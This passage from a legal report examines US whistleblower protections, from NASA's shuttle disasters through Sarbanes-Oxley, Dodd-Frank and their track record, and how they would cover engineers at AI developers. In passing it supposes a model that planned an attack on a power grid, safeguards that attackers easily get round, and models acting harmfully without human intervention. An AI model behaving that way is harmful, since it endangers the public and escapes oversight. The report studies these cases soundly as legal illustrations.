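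Federal employees have another advantage, which is that they can get a hazard investigated without first suffering retaliation. A whistleblower named Harris alleged that from 1989 to 1999 NASA had let shuttles fly with more electromagnetic interference between their systems than its safety margins allowed. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel found a substantial likelihood of specific danger to the public and ordered NASA to investigate and report in writing, although NASA itself had approved the flights.

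### Protection for contractors

A separate law of October 1986 was the first to protect employees of defence contractors. Clark, a campaigner for whistleblowers, described it as part of the aftermath of Challenger but also as "largely symbolic". House members knew about Thiokol's treatment of its engineers, having discussed it that May in connection with Markey's resolution, but this does not show that the case led them to pass the contractor law.

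The law did not protect the two men. It applied only to reprisals on or after 18 October 1986, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and Thiokol had reassigned them months earlier. It also protected only reports of a substantial violation of law related to a contract. Boisjoly had warned that an O-ring might fail in cold weather, and such a warning need not involve any violation.

Contractors' engineers waited more than two decades for protection that fitted his case. The amendment history in the U.S. Code shows two main steps:

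| Year | What Congress added |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; complaints to NASA's inspector general about reprisals on NASA work; a right to sue if the agency denies relief or takes too long |
| 2013 | Explicit coverage of mismanagement, waste and lawbreaking on NASA contracts; employees of subcontractors; reports made inside the company to someone responsible for dealing with misconduct |

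In 1992, Congress protected nuclear workers who reported concerns internally. Engineers on the shuttle's contracts did not get that protection until about twenty years later, after the shuttle had stopped flying.

Under the 2013 version, a worker has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency can then order the contractor to reinstate the worker and pay damages. The contributing-factor test applies, and no employment agreement can waive these rights.

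McDonald and Boisjoly would have had a much stronger, though not certain, case under this law. Their warnings to NASA officials on the eve of the launch would probably have counted as protected disclosures. But Thiokol punished them for testifying to a presidential commission, and the statute's list of recipients includes Congress, inspectors general and courts, but not presidential commissions. They would have had to argue that the inquiry was an "administrative proceeding" about waste, fraud or abuse on a NASA contract, or that the company was also punishing them for their earlier warnings.

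The law also addresses the suspicion that NASA had wanted the men out of the way, though Garrison denied that NASA had played any part in the transfers. The 2013 version forbids a reprisal even when an agency official requests it, unless the official has authority to give a binding order and does so. In April 2026, Senator Peters asked the Senate to take up a bill that would protect contractors' whistleblowers when a federal employee orders the reprisal (Congressional Record, 2026).

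### Columbia

NASA had its safety office, its confidential channel and a stronger law for its own employees when the shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. During the ascent, foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three requests for images. Mission managers did not pursue them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the seven astronauts died.

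The board's 2003 report suggests that engineers' concerns reached managers no more easily than in 1986, and in one respect less easily. Thiokol's engineers had argued their case directly to the NASA officials responsible for the boosters. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who wanted the images, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it to the managers. Members of the assessment team told investigators they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed their concerns, and a statute that forbids dismissal and demotion does little to prevent ridicule.

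In both disasters, the burden of proof also fell on whoever wanted the programme to stop. Locke told a House committee in 1986 that Thiokol's engineers had been unable to prove a colder launch unsafe. In 2003 the engineers needed images to show that the damage was dangerous, but managers would not get the images without evidence of danger.

Columbia was a single flight, and investigators of a disaster will tend to find the warnings that failed. Engineers may have stopped other launches after 1986 without attracting attention. Still, the board thought the problem was serious enough to require another reorganisation. It found that shuttle safety staff still depended on the programme for money, and recommended giving them independent funding. It also recommended that a separate technical authority control the shuttle's engineering requirements and decide on any exceptions.

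### Silenced and overruled warnings

Clark took Challenger as proof that employees were not free to dissent and needed legal protection. That fits the punishment of Boisjoly and McDonald at Thiokol after the accident, but it does not explain the launch. Both men gave their warning in time, and Thiokol's managers and the NASA officials on the call heard it and overruled it. A right to sue over retaliation does not require managers to follow an engineer's advice.

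But the commission found that the NASA officials who had heard Thiokol's concerns did not pass them on to the superiors who made the final decision. In a passage Winder quoted, it concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. A rule requiring a contractor's objections to be sent to the final decision-makers along with its recommendation would have addressed this directly. Thiokol offered something similar during the redesign, when Locke promised that engineers who disagreed with the company's final proposal could present their views to NASA and to an outside committee of experts.

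Legal protection might still have helped that evening. Boisjoly recalled that only he and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, kept arguing during the call and most of the other engineers said nothing. He blamed a lack of conviction or courage. If some of them feared for their jobs, a strong law might have encouraged them to speak. It might also have encouraged someone to telephone a more senior NASA official, although the caller would have had to find the right person within hours and trust a legal remedy that takes months.

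The case for protecting engineers is stronger during the inquiry. Boisjoly wrote that NASA spent two or three weeks investigating whether an O-ring had twisted, after he had told its staff that the photograph showed only smeared grease. The commission needed people who knew the joints and were willing to contradict their employer. If such people expect to lose their jobs for testifying, investigators in the next inquiry will learn less about how to prevent another accident.

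Thiokol's managers could not launch a shuttle on their own, so an engineer they had overruled could still try to persuade someone above them. At a frontier AI company, the same executives may both reject a tester's warning and decide to release the model.

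## What did Sarbanes-Oxley add after Enron, and which AI companies does it reach?

The best-known warning at Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went to its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, who had the power to act on it. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president with a background in accounting, wrote to him that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals" because of the partnerships it was using to keep losses and debt out of its accounts. She met Lay a week later and gave him a longer memo.

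Watkins had warned Lay that Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, had worked on some of the deals, but he asked it to look into her claims. Two days after Watkins met Lay, one of the firm's lawyers advised Enron, at its request, on how to handle her, including the risks of dismissing her. He wrote that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers, but that she might sue anyway or take her allegations to a regulator. Enron kept her on. In October the firm concluded that a wider investigation was unnecessary, and Enron went bankrupt that December.

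The lawyer's email later reached Congress, where senators cited it as evidence that the law encouraged silence. The telecoms company WorldCom admitted to another huge accounting fraud in June 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. Most of the Act concerns accounts and auditors, but three sections deal with whistleblowers.

### Complaint channels, retaliation and prison

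Section 301 lets employees report accounting concerns without going through the chief executive. Every company listed on a US stock exchange must have an audit committee made up of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including anonymous ones from employees. Watkins's first memo was also anonymous, but she had nobody independent to send it to. The section does not require the committee to tell the employee or the government what it did about a complaint.

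Section 806 is the anti-retaliation provision. It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be one of six things:

- mail fraud
- wire fraud, which covers fraud by phone or internet
- bank fraud
- securities fraud
- a breach of any SEC rule
- a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee may report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or anyone in the company with authority to investigate misconduct. By including internal reports, Congress avoided the dispute over them that had divided the courts in the nuclear cases. The list does not include the press, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) the Ninth Circuit rejected the claims of two Boeing auditors whom the company had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its internal controls.

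A worker now has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, she can take the case to federal court. If she wins, she is entitled to reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

Section 1107 makes some retaliation a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. It forbids harming a person, including by interfering with her job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. It covers private companies as well as public ones, and every federal crime, not just fraud. In other ways it is much narrower than section 806. A report to a supervisor does not count, the information must be true, and a prosecutor has to prove intent to retaliate beyond reasonable doubt. A worker who wants compensation has to use another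 law. Boisjoly met the same obstacle when he tried to sue Thiokol under the older criminal statutes on witnesses.

Watkins's memo to Lay concerned misleading accounts and went to someone who could investigate them, so it would have met the requirements of section 806, though not those of section 1107.

### How the contributing-factor test reached corporate fraud

When employees say they were fired for reporting fraud, section 806 applies the burden of proof from AIR21, a 2000 aviation law that protects airline workers who report breaches of air safety rules. AIR21 followed the nuclear law as Congress amended it in 1992, including the early screening of weak complaints. The 1992 amendments had taken the contributing-factor test from the 1989 law for federal employees.

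California adopted the same test in 2003, in response to the same wave of corporate scandals. Section 1102.6 of its Labor Code applies the test to claims under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute.

Many courts kept using an older test from discrimination cases, which required the worker to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court ended this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that the shop would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson reported this, and PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. The court held that he did not have to disprove the company's explanation.

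That is a considerable advantage for AI engineers in California, but only if they have reported a breach of law, as section 1102.5 still requires.

### Rewards and contracts after the financial crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, added the SEC's reward programme. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects.

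Dodd-Frank also banned retaliation, with better remedies than section 806. A worker can go straight to federal court, usually within six years, and can recover twice her lost pay. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years could claim $600,000 in back pay under section 806 and $1.2 million under Dodd-Frank.

The same Act doubled section 806's original 90-day deadline, gave workers a right to a jury trial, and voided agreements that waive their rights or force these claims into private arbitration. It also extended the section to subsidiaries whose results appear in a public company's consolidated accounts, a change that now matters for AI.

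In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from communicating with its staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule, and so can the agreement's wording alone. The SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, was against KBR, an engineering contractor that made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without permission from its lawyers. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no one whom the statement had stopped from communicating with it.

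The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements required departing staff to give up any whistleblower reward. Whistleblowers relied on the rule in 2024 when they asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so a contract that stops an engineer from telling a journalist or an outside safety researcher about a dangerous model does not break it.

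### Three Supreme Court cases

Congress wrote these provisions quickly, and left the courts to settle whom they covered.

In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors. The case concerned two employees of private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. Mutual funds are public companies but usually have no employees, so anyone likely to notice a fraud on their investors works for a contractor. The majority pointed out that Enron's accountants at Arthur Andersen were also contractors. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling could reach a babysitter who worked for an employee of a public company. The majority did not settle how far the protection goes, and some lower courts have since limited it. A federal court in Pennsylvania, for example,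 refused to apply it to a man who said his private employer was overcharging a public client, because the alleged fraud was not against the client's shareholders.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed Dodd-Frank's protection for whistleblowers. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, which Somers had not done, so the Court held unanimously that the law's ban on retaliation did not cover him. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley would have protected his internal report, but he had missed the deadline to file a complaint under it.

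The decision gives a careful employee an odd incentive to go to the SEC before her own manager. If she tells both, Dodd-Frank protects her even when the company punishes her only for what she told the manager. If she tells the manager first and he fires her before she reports to the SEC, she loses the chance of double back pay. The Fifth Circuit created much the same incentive for nuclear inspectors in 1984, although here the employee at least keeps her claim under section 806. Watkins went to Lay and not to the SEC, so she would have had no claim under Dodd-Frank.

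*Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), which freed whistleblowers from having to prove retaliatory intent, was also a section 806 case. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. UBS dismissed him after he told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant it. A jury recommended damages of nearly $1 million. UBS argued that the word "discriminate" in section 806 implied hostility. The Court held that an employer discriminates when it treats a worker worse because of her report, even if it feels no hostility towards her. It accepted that the contributing-factor test favours employers less than other tests do, and said this was by design.

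### Which AI developers does section 806 cover?

Section 806 mainly covers companies that must file public reports with the SEC. A company is covered if it registers a class of its securities, which it must do to list on a US exchange, or if it sells shares under a registration statement that the SEC has declared effective. Until 2026 this excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. It already covered Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, as well as Meta and Microsoft, which are public companies.

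xAI came in through a merger. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the rocket company acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and includes its results in the consolidated accounts. SpaceX was still private then. It raised $75 billion in a public offering that June, as Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, reported. Because of the change Congress made in 2010, xAI's employees now have the same protection as the staff who build the rockets.

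Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. The filing did not extend section 806 to its employees, because the section does not mention companies whose registration is still pending. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and the shares started trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to Anthropic (2026). An employee fired in October for questioning a draft of the prospectus would have had no claim under section 806. If the company had instead fired her in December for the same October question, she probably would have had one, because the section applied to the company by then.

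Section 806 still does not cover OpenAI. ABC News reported in June that the company had confidentially filed draft paperwork for an IPO (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but a confidential draft does not bring a company under the section. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI was delaying the offering amid concerns about AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). He said the IPO window had been pushed to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

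| Developer | Under section 806? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta and Microsoft | Yes | Listed companies |
| xAI | Since June 2026 | Consolidated subsidiary of SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Since 18 November 2026 | Its own share registration took effect |
| OpenAI | Not directly | Still private; offering postponed to 2027 |

OpenAI's staff have some protection under securities law. Private companies can defraud investors too, and the SEC brought such a case against Theranos, the blood-testing company, in 2018. Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to any employer, so it would protect an OpenAI engineer who told the SEC that the company was deceiving its private backers. It would not protect her if she told only her manager. She might try to use *Lawson v. FMR*, since OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, but she would probably have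 to show that she was reporting a fraud on Microsoft's shareholders.

*Lawson v. FMR* could be more useful to employees of the outside firms that test models for Anthropic or Google. If an evaluator discovered that a publicly traded client was misdescribing her results to investors, she could reasonably argue that section 806 protects her from retaliation by her own employer. Other existing whistleblower laws offer these employees very little protection.

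Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which limits the law's coverage of its employees. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022) that section 806 did not protect a Morgan Stanley employee who had worked in Hong Kong. Researchers in London would very likely be unprotected too and have to rely on British law.

Listed companies must also comply with section 301. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as "controlled" because a single share held by its founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. SpaceX, which Musk controls, describes itself the same way. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from several of its governance rules, and SpaceX told investors that it intended to use those exemptions. The exemptions do not cover the audit committee, although a newly listed company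 has a year to make that committee fully independent. Both companies therefore need an anonymous complaint channel that their executives do not run. The channel must take complaints about accounting and auditing. A company may also accept safety reports through it, but Sarbanes-Oxley does not require this.

### Turning a danger into a fraud

Section 806 protects reports on six subjects, and safety is not one of them. In *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corp.* (2014), Christian Nielsen said that AECOM, a listed engineering company, had fired him for reporting that staff were marking fire-safety designs as approved without a proper review. He argued that this amounted to a fraud on shareholders because a fire could have damaged the company. A federal appeals court in New York found the link too remote for his belief to be reasonable and upheld the dismissal of his claim. It did so even though it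 accepted a fairly generous reading of the statute, under which an employee's report need not set out every element of a fraud.

The California engineer whose model planned an attack on a power grid would have the same difficulty, even if her company were listed and she had told her manager. Her report describes a threat to people who rely on the grid. Section 806 would protect her only if she also reasonably believed that the company was misleading its investors about something that matters to them.

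It may be easier to show that the risk matters to investors. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. If a company worth $1 trillion had a 2 percent chance of an accident that would halve its value, the expected loss would be $10 billion. Investors would want to know about that risk even though the accident would probably never happen. Courts weigh the two factors without calculating an expected loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In this respect, securities law leaves more room for warnings about unlikely disasters than the law for federal employees, which does not protect warnings of speculative harm.

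But the engineer also has to identify what the company said or misleadingly left out, which is harder when its prospectus is frank. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might act harmfully "at scale without human intervention", as Nolan reports. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) adds that the company might develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place. An employee who warned of these dangers in general terms would be telling investors nothing new. Boisjoly lost his fraud claim for a similar reason, since NASA already knew about the O-rings.

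A specific test result could change this. In 2018 Alphabet warned investors about possible privacy failures without mentioning that it had already found a software flaw that had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of users. The Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue in 2021, reasoning that a company can mislead people by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. If the engineer's company told investors that attackers "could" get round its safeguards, after her tests had shown that they easily did, she would have a plausible claim. Her claim would be stronger if the company had said that the safeguards worked.

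Statements of opinion are harder to attack. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models as a fairly ordinary problem. Before the filing, *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, 2026) had suggested that a mild account of the danger would leave the company exposed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning models with human intentions, had just written publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10 percent, though he considered the risk from current models low.

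A colleague who agreed with Hubinger would still struggle to call the prospectus a fraud because, according to Nolan, it acknowledges that concern about existential risk exists within the company. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached it, such as contrary advice from its own lawyers. That rule gives an AI engineer a stronger argument than Boisjoly had before Judge Winder, who ruled against him partly because the launch certificate was a matter of judgement. If a company told investors that it believed a model was safe but did not disclose failed tests its staff had reported, the omission could be misleading even if its executives were sincere.

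Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not remove the difficulty. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. An employee might think that a rushed release goes against that purpose. But Delaware law lets only stockholders with a minimum stake sue over how the company balances these interests, and courts often treat broad statements of commitment as too vague to deceive an investor.

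More fundamentally, securities law measures a danger by what it costs shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The same gap affects whistleblowers. If the attack on the grid were hard to trace to the model, or the company could avoid paying for the damage, shareholders would lose less and the engineer's claim would be weaker, even though the blackout would be just as bad.

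An engineer's protection may also depend on how she words her first email. If she has just found the problem, she is far more likely to write "This model could help someone black out a region," which is a safety warning, than "We told investors that our safeguards stop this, and my tests show they don't," which is a report of possible securities fraud.

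## How well have these protections worked?

An engineer whose report falls within section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley still has to win her retaliation claim, and very few people have. Expectations were high when Congress passed the law. Tom Devine, legal director of a whistleblower advocacy group, called it "the promised land".

### Retaliation claims

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) covers all the Labor Department's section 806 decisions from the law's first three years, more than 700 by Moberly's count, and records the reasons for each result. Many earlier studies of employment cases had used only published decisions, which can be unrepresentative. OSHA investigates a complaint first, and a party who disagrees with its finding can ask for a hearing before a department judge.

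| | OSHA investigation | Hearing before a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 361 | 93 |
| Employee won | 13 (3.6%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| Losing cases rejected on legal grounds | 66.7% | 95.2% |
| Losing cases filed too late | 18% | About a third |
| Employee's win rate when causation was decided | 10.7% | 55.6% |

Most employees who lost never got a ruling on whether the company had punished them for reporting. Some had missed the filing deadline, which was then 90 days. Others worked for private subsidiaries or contractors of public companies, and the judges held that the law did not cover them. The department's judges and its appeal board also rejected claims from people who had reported fraud in general instead of securities fraud, or whose reports seemed too vague. The 2010 amendments and *Lawson v. FMR* have since removed some of these obstacles.

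The contributing-factor test is meant to make causation easier for workers to prove, but OSHA found for the worker in only about one in nine of the cases where it decided causation. Judges applying the same test found for the worker more than half the time. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the test, and suggested that its regulations and tight budget were partly responsible. However, the judges' figure is a weak benchmark because only six workers won before them, so they decided causation in at most about ten cases. Workers who continue to a hearing may also have better claims than those who give up.

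Moberly proposed either giving OSHA more money for investigations or taking them away from it. The Labor Department has since proposed moving most of the whistleblower statutes to another of its offices in fiscal 2027. According to JD Supra, OSHA would keep 76 of its whistleblower employees, about two-thirds of the current staff.

Workers' chances of winning a ruling did not improve as the law aged. By June 2010 the department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and rejected 1,066, the Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported. The latest figures from OSHA cover the fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

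| Outcome at OSHA | Sarbanes-Oxley | Nuclear law | All its whistleblower statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling for the worker | 9 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settlement | 156 (19%) | 43 (27%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissal | 466 (58%) | 91 (57%) | 10,808 (57%) |
| Worker took the case to federal court | 89 (11%) | 6 (4%) | 325 (2%) |
| Worker withdrew | 83 (10%) | 17 (11%) | 3,097 (16%) |
| Total | 803 | 159 | 19,003 |

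A worker with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim was about 17 times as likely to settle as to win a ruling. Counting both settlements and wins, about 21 percent of workers got something under Sarbanes-Oxley and 28 percent under the nuclear law. OSHA does not publish the amounts alongside these totals, so a settlement might mean full back pay or a few weeks' wages. The totals also exclude later outcomes before Labor Department judges or in federal court, where a jury found for Trevor Murray against UBS.

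There are so few rulings that one year can distort a trend. OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21* lists seven rulings in favor of workers who filed Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in fiscal 2017, almost as many as in the next six years combined.

### What the win rate leaves out

Lawyers who defend companies told the Center for Public Integrity in 2010 that the win rate is low because most of the claims are weak. This may be partly true. A worker who loses her job for poor performance may sincerely believe she was fired for a complaint she made months earlier. Filing with OSHA is also much easier than suing, so people file more doubtful claims.

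Employers are also more likely to settle strong claims, which removes them from the win rate. Suppose 100 workers file claims, and companies fired 30 of them for their reports. The companies expect to lose those 30 cases and settle 27 of them. If OSHA then decides the other 73 claims correctly, it rules for three workers, a win rate of 4 percent, even though every worker who suffered retaliation got some remedy. But OSHA would also have a win rate of 4 percent if nobody settled and it wrongly dismissed 26 of the 30 good claims. The win rate alone therefore cannot show whether the law works well or fails most of the people it was meant to protect.

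Moberly's findings suggest that some employees lost for reasons other than weak claims. Those who missed the 90-day filing deadline lost however good their evidence was, as did those whose employers the law didn't cover.

Retaliation that a law prevents leaves no record. If Enron had asked its lawyers how to handle Sherron Watkins a year later than it did, they would have had to warn the company about section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If managers heed such a warning and don't retaliate, the employee has no claim to file, and the case never appears in OSHA's figures.

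A fall in complaints is ambiguous. Nuclear workers filed 31 retaliation complaints with OSHA in fiscal 2018 and 13 in fiscal 2023. Plants may have treated workers better, or fewer workers may have thought a complaint was worth the trouble.

### Who uncovers fraud

Protecting whistleblowers benefits the public more if they reveal things that nobody else would find. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. In the 2007 version of the paper, they credited employees with 19 percent of the cases, industry regulators with 16 percent, the media with 14 percent, and no group with more than a fifth.

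Employees were among the most important sources, but others exposed most frauds. People and bodies with an explicit duty to look for fraud uncovered only 35 percent of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards. The Act's rules on accounts and auditors may have contributed more to this improvement than its whistleblower sections did.

In about four-fifths of the fraud study's cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. That share is higher than the 57 to 67 percent in the 30 case studies of whistleblowers mentioned earlier, though both samples contain only people whose disclosures became known. Most of the years in the fraud study came before section 806 existed, so the study cannot show whether that protection later helped employees.

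Employees did better when they could sue under the False Claims Act and share in the proceeds, as Roger Boisjoly tried to do. Business Ethics (2010) quotes the paper's conclusion that employees otherwise "seem to lose from whistle blowing". These suits are common in healthcare because the government pays for much of it in America. Employees revealed about 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with about 14 percent elsewhere.

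Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards had increased frivolous suits, and they recommended extending them to corporate fraud in general. Congress created the SEC's reward programme the same year.

### Why rewards may matter more than protection

An anti-retaliation provision can at best put a worker roughly back where she started. Suppose an engineer expects that reporting a fraud will cost her $600,000 in pay. With a one-in-five chance of recovering all of it, her expected loss is $480,000. This estimate is optimistic, because about one in five workers who filed Sarbanes-Oxley complaints with OSHA got any positive result, and some of them probably settled for less than they had lost. A careful person might therefore keep quiet even though retaliation is illegal.

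A reward can change the calculation. If the SEC collected $10 million because of her information and gave her 20 percent, she would receive $2 million. A one-in-four chance of that is worth $500,000, slightly more than her expected loss. She would not have to prove that anyone had punished her to receive it.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, of which some 12,000 came from two people. That year the SEC gave awards to 48 people and refused them to 275, so about one in seven of those with a final decision received one. The odds for most people who report are hard to estimate but probably much lower, because most people's tips lead to no qualifying case. One whistleblower in 2025 qualified for an award but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything from the wrongdoer.

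The SEC's annual award totals also vary widely. It awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). In fiscal 2025 the total fell to just over $60 million, which Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* called the lowest since 2017. The SEC then refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. But by the end of that fiscal year it had awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). Added to the $2.2 billion that Bullock and Arnold reported in mid-2025, this brings the programme's total above $2.35 billion.

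Future awards depend on how vigorously the SEC enforces the law. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion. Awards are capped at 30 percent of the money collected, so those from these cases could total at most about $330 million, even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the companies had paid in full. The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases or the amount of money.

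Rewards also affect when people report and whom they tell first. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in or profited from the misconduct. The SEC can also pay more to someone who used the company's internal reporting system as well, which partly offsets the incentive *Digital Realty* gave employees to go to the SEC before their managers.

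The payments show that whistleblowers helped the SEC win cases. They do not show how much fraud the programme prevented.

### Whether companies behave better

Accounting researchers have tried several ways to measure whether whistleblowing prevents misconduct. Jaron Wilde (2017) compared companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley with similar companies. He found that, after a complaint, the accused companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax. Since most such complaints fail, this suggests that even a losing claim may make a company more careful. But employees may tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst, in which case some of these companies would have improved anyway. The study also measures the effect of complaints, not of the legal protection, and some employees might have complained without it.

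Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that after Dodd-Frank, accounting fraud fell more among companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards than among companies that already faced a similar threat. The second group had faced that threat before 2010 because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state.

This comes closer to isolating the effect of a law, but it has two weaknesses. Companies that attract state pension funds may differ from others in ways that affect fraud. Fraud is also hard to count, because a good reward programme should both deter it and expose more of it, so the true number of frauds may have fallen even if the number detected stays the same.

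Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) used records from a large provider of whistleblower hotlines and found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Many reports may therefore mean that employees trust the hotline and that managers fix problems before they reach a court, rather than that the company is in trouble. However, managers who encourage reports may also run their companies better in other ways, so a company that only installed a hotline might see no such benefit.

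All three studies concern companies that mostly had a lot to lose from lawsuits and regulators. They provide some evidence that whistleblowing deters financial misconduct, and Berger and Lee's results suggest that rewards contribute to this. None tests whether an anti-retaliation provision deters misconduct without rewards or active enforcement.

### Allegations at nuclear plants

The evidence about physical danger is better in nuclear power, because the NRC records what workers and others report and whether it can confirm their reports. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations about reactors, their suppliers and other users of radioactive material, down from 268 in 2023. The yearly number ranged from about 170 to 270 between 2020 and 2024.

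One allegation can contain several concerns. Over those five years, the NRC substantiated about 22 percent of the concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about other users of radioactive material. In 2024 the shares were lower, at 18 and 39 percent, though some of that year's concerns were still open. If roughly one reactor concern in five is substantiated, the NRC has good reason to look into all of them.

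Not all of these reports come from whistleblowers, however. Companies supplied 48 percent of the 2024 concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking, usually after starting their own investigations. NRC inspectors contributed others.

Retaliation was the most common concern reported to the NRC in 2024. Of the retaliation complaints about reactors, 41 percent included enough facts to suggest that the employer had punished someone for raising a safety issue. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 retaliation complaints, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Among the closed complaints that had included enough facts, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew after being offered mediation or an investigation.

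The NRC's investigators opened 90 cases of all kinds in fiscal 2025, 9 percent more than in the previous year, and closed 98, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026). Retaliation investigations also rose but stayed well below their pre-pandemic level.

Many allegations at one plant can be a bad sign, because workers who trust their managers usually have less reason to go to the government. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, the number rose from four in 2023 to 21 in 2024, and the NRC confirmed that workers in the operations department felt discouraged from raising concerns. According to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, the plant had three allegations in 2025. The Millstone plant had nine between January 2022 and June 2026.

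The NRC treats a high number of reports as a possible warning, while Stubben and Welch associate it with better results, probably because the reports go to different recipients. A worker who uses the company's hotline gives managers a chance to act, but one who goes to the regulator may have given up on them. A government that counted only the reports it received could easily assume a company was safe because its workers stayed silent.

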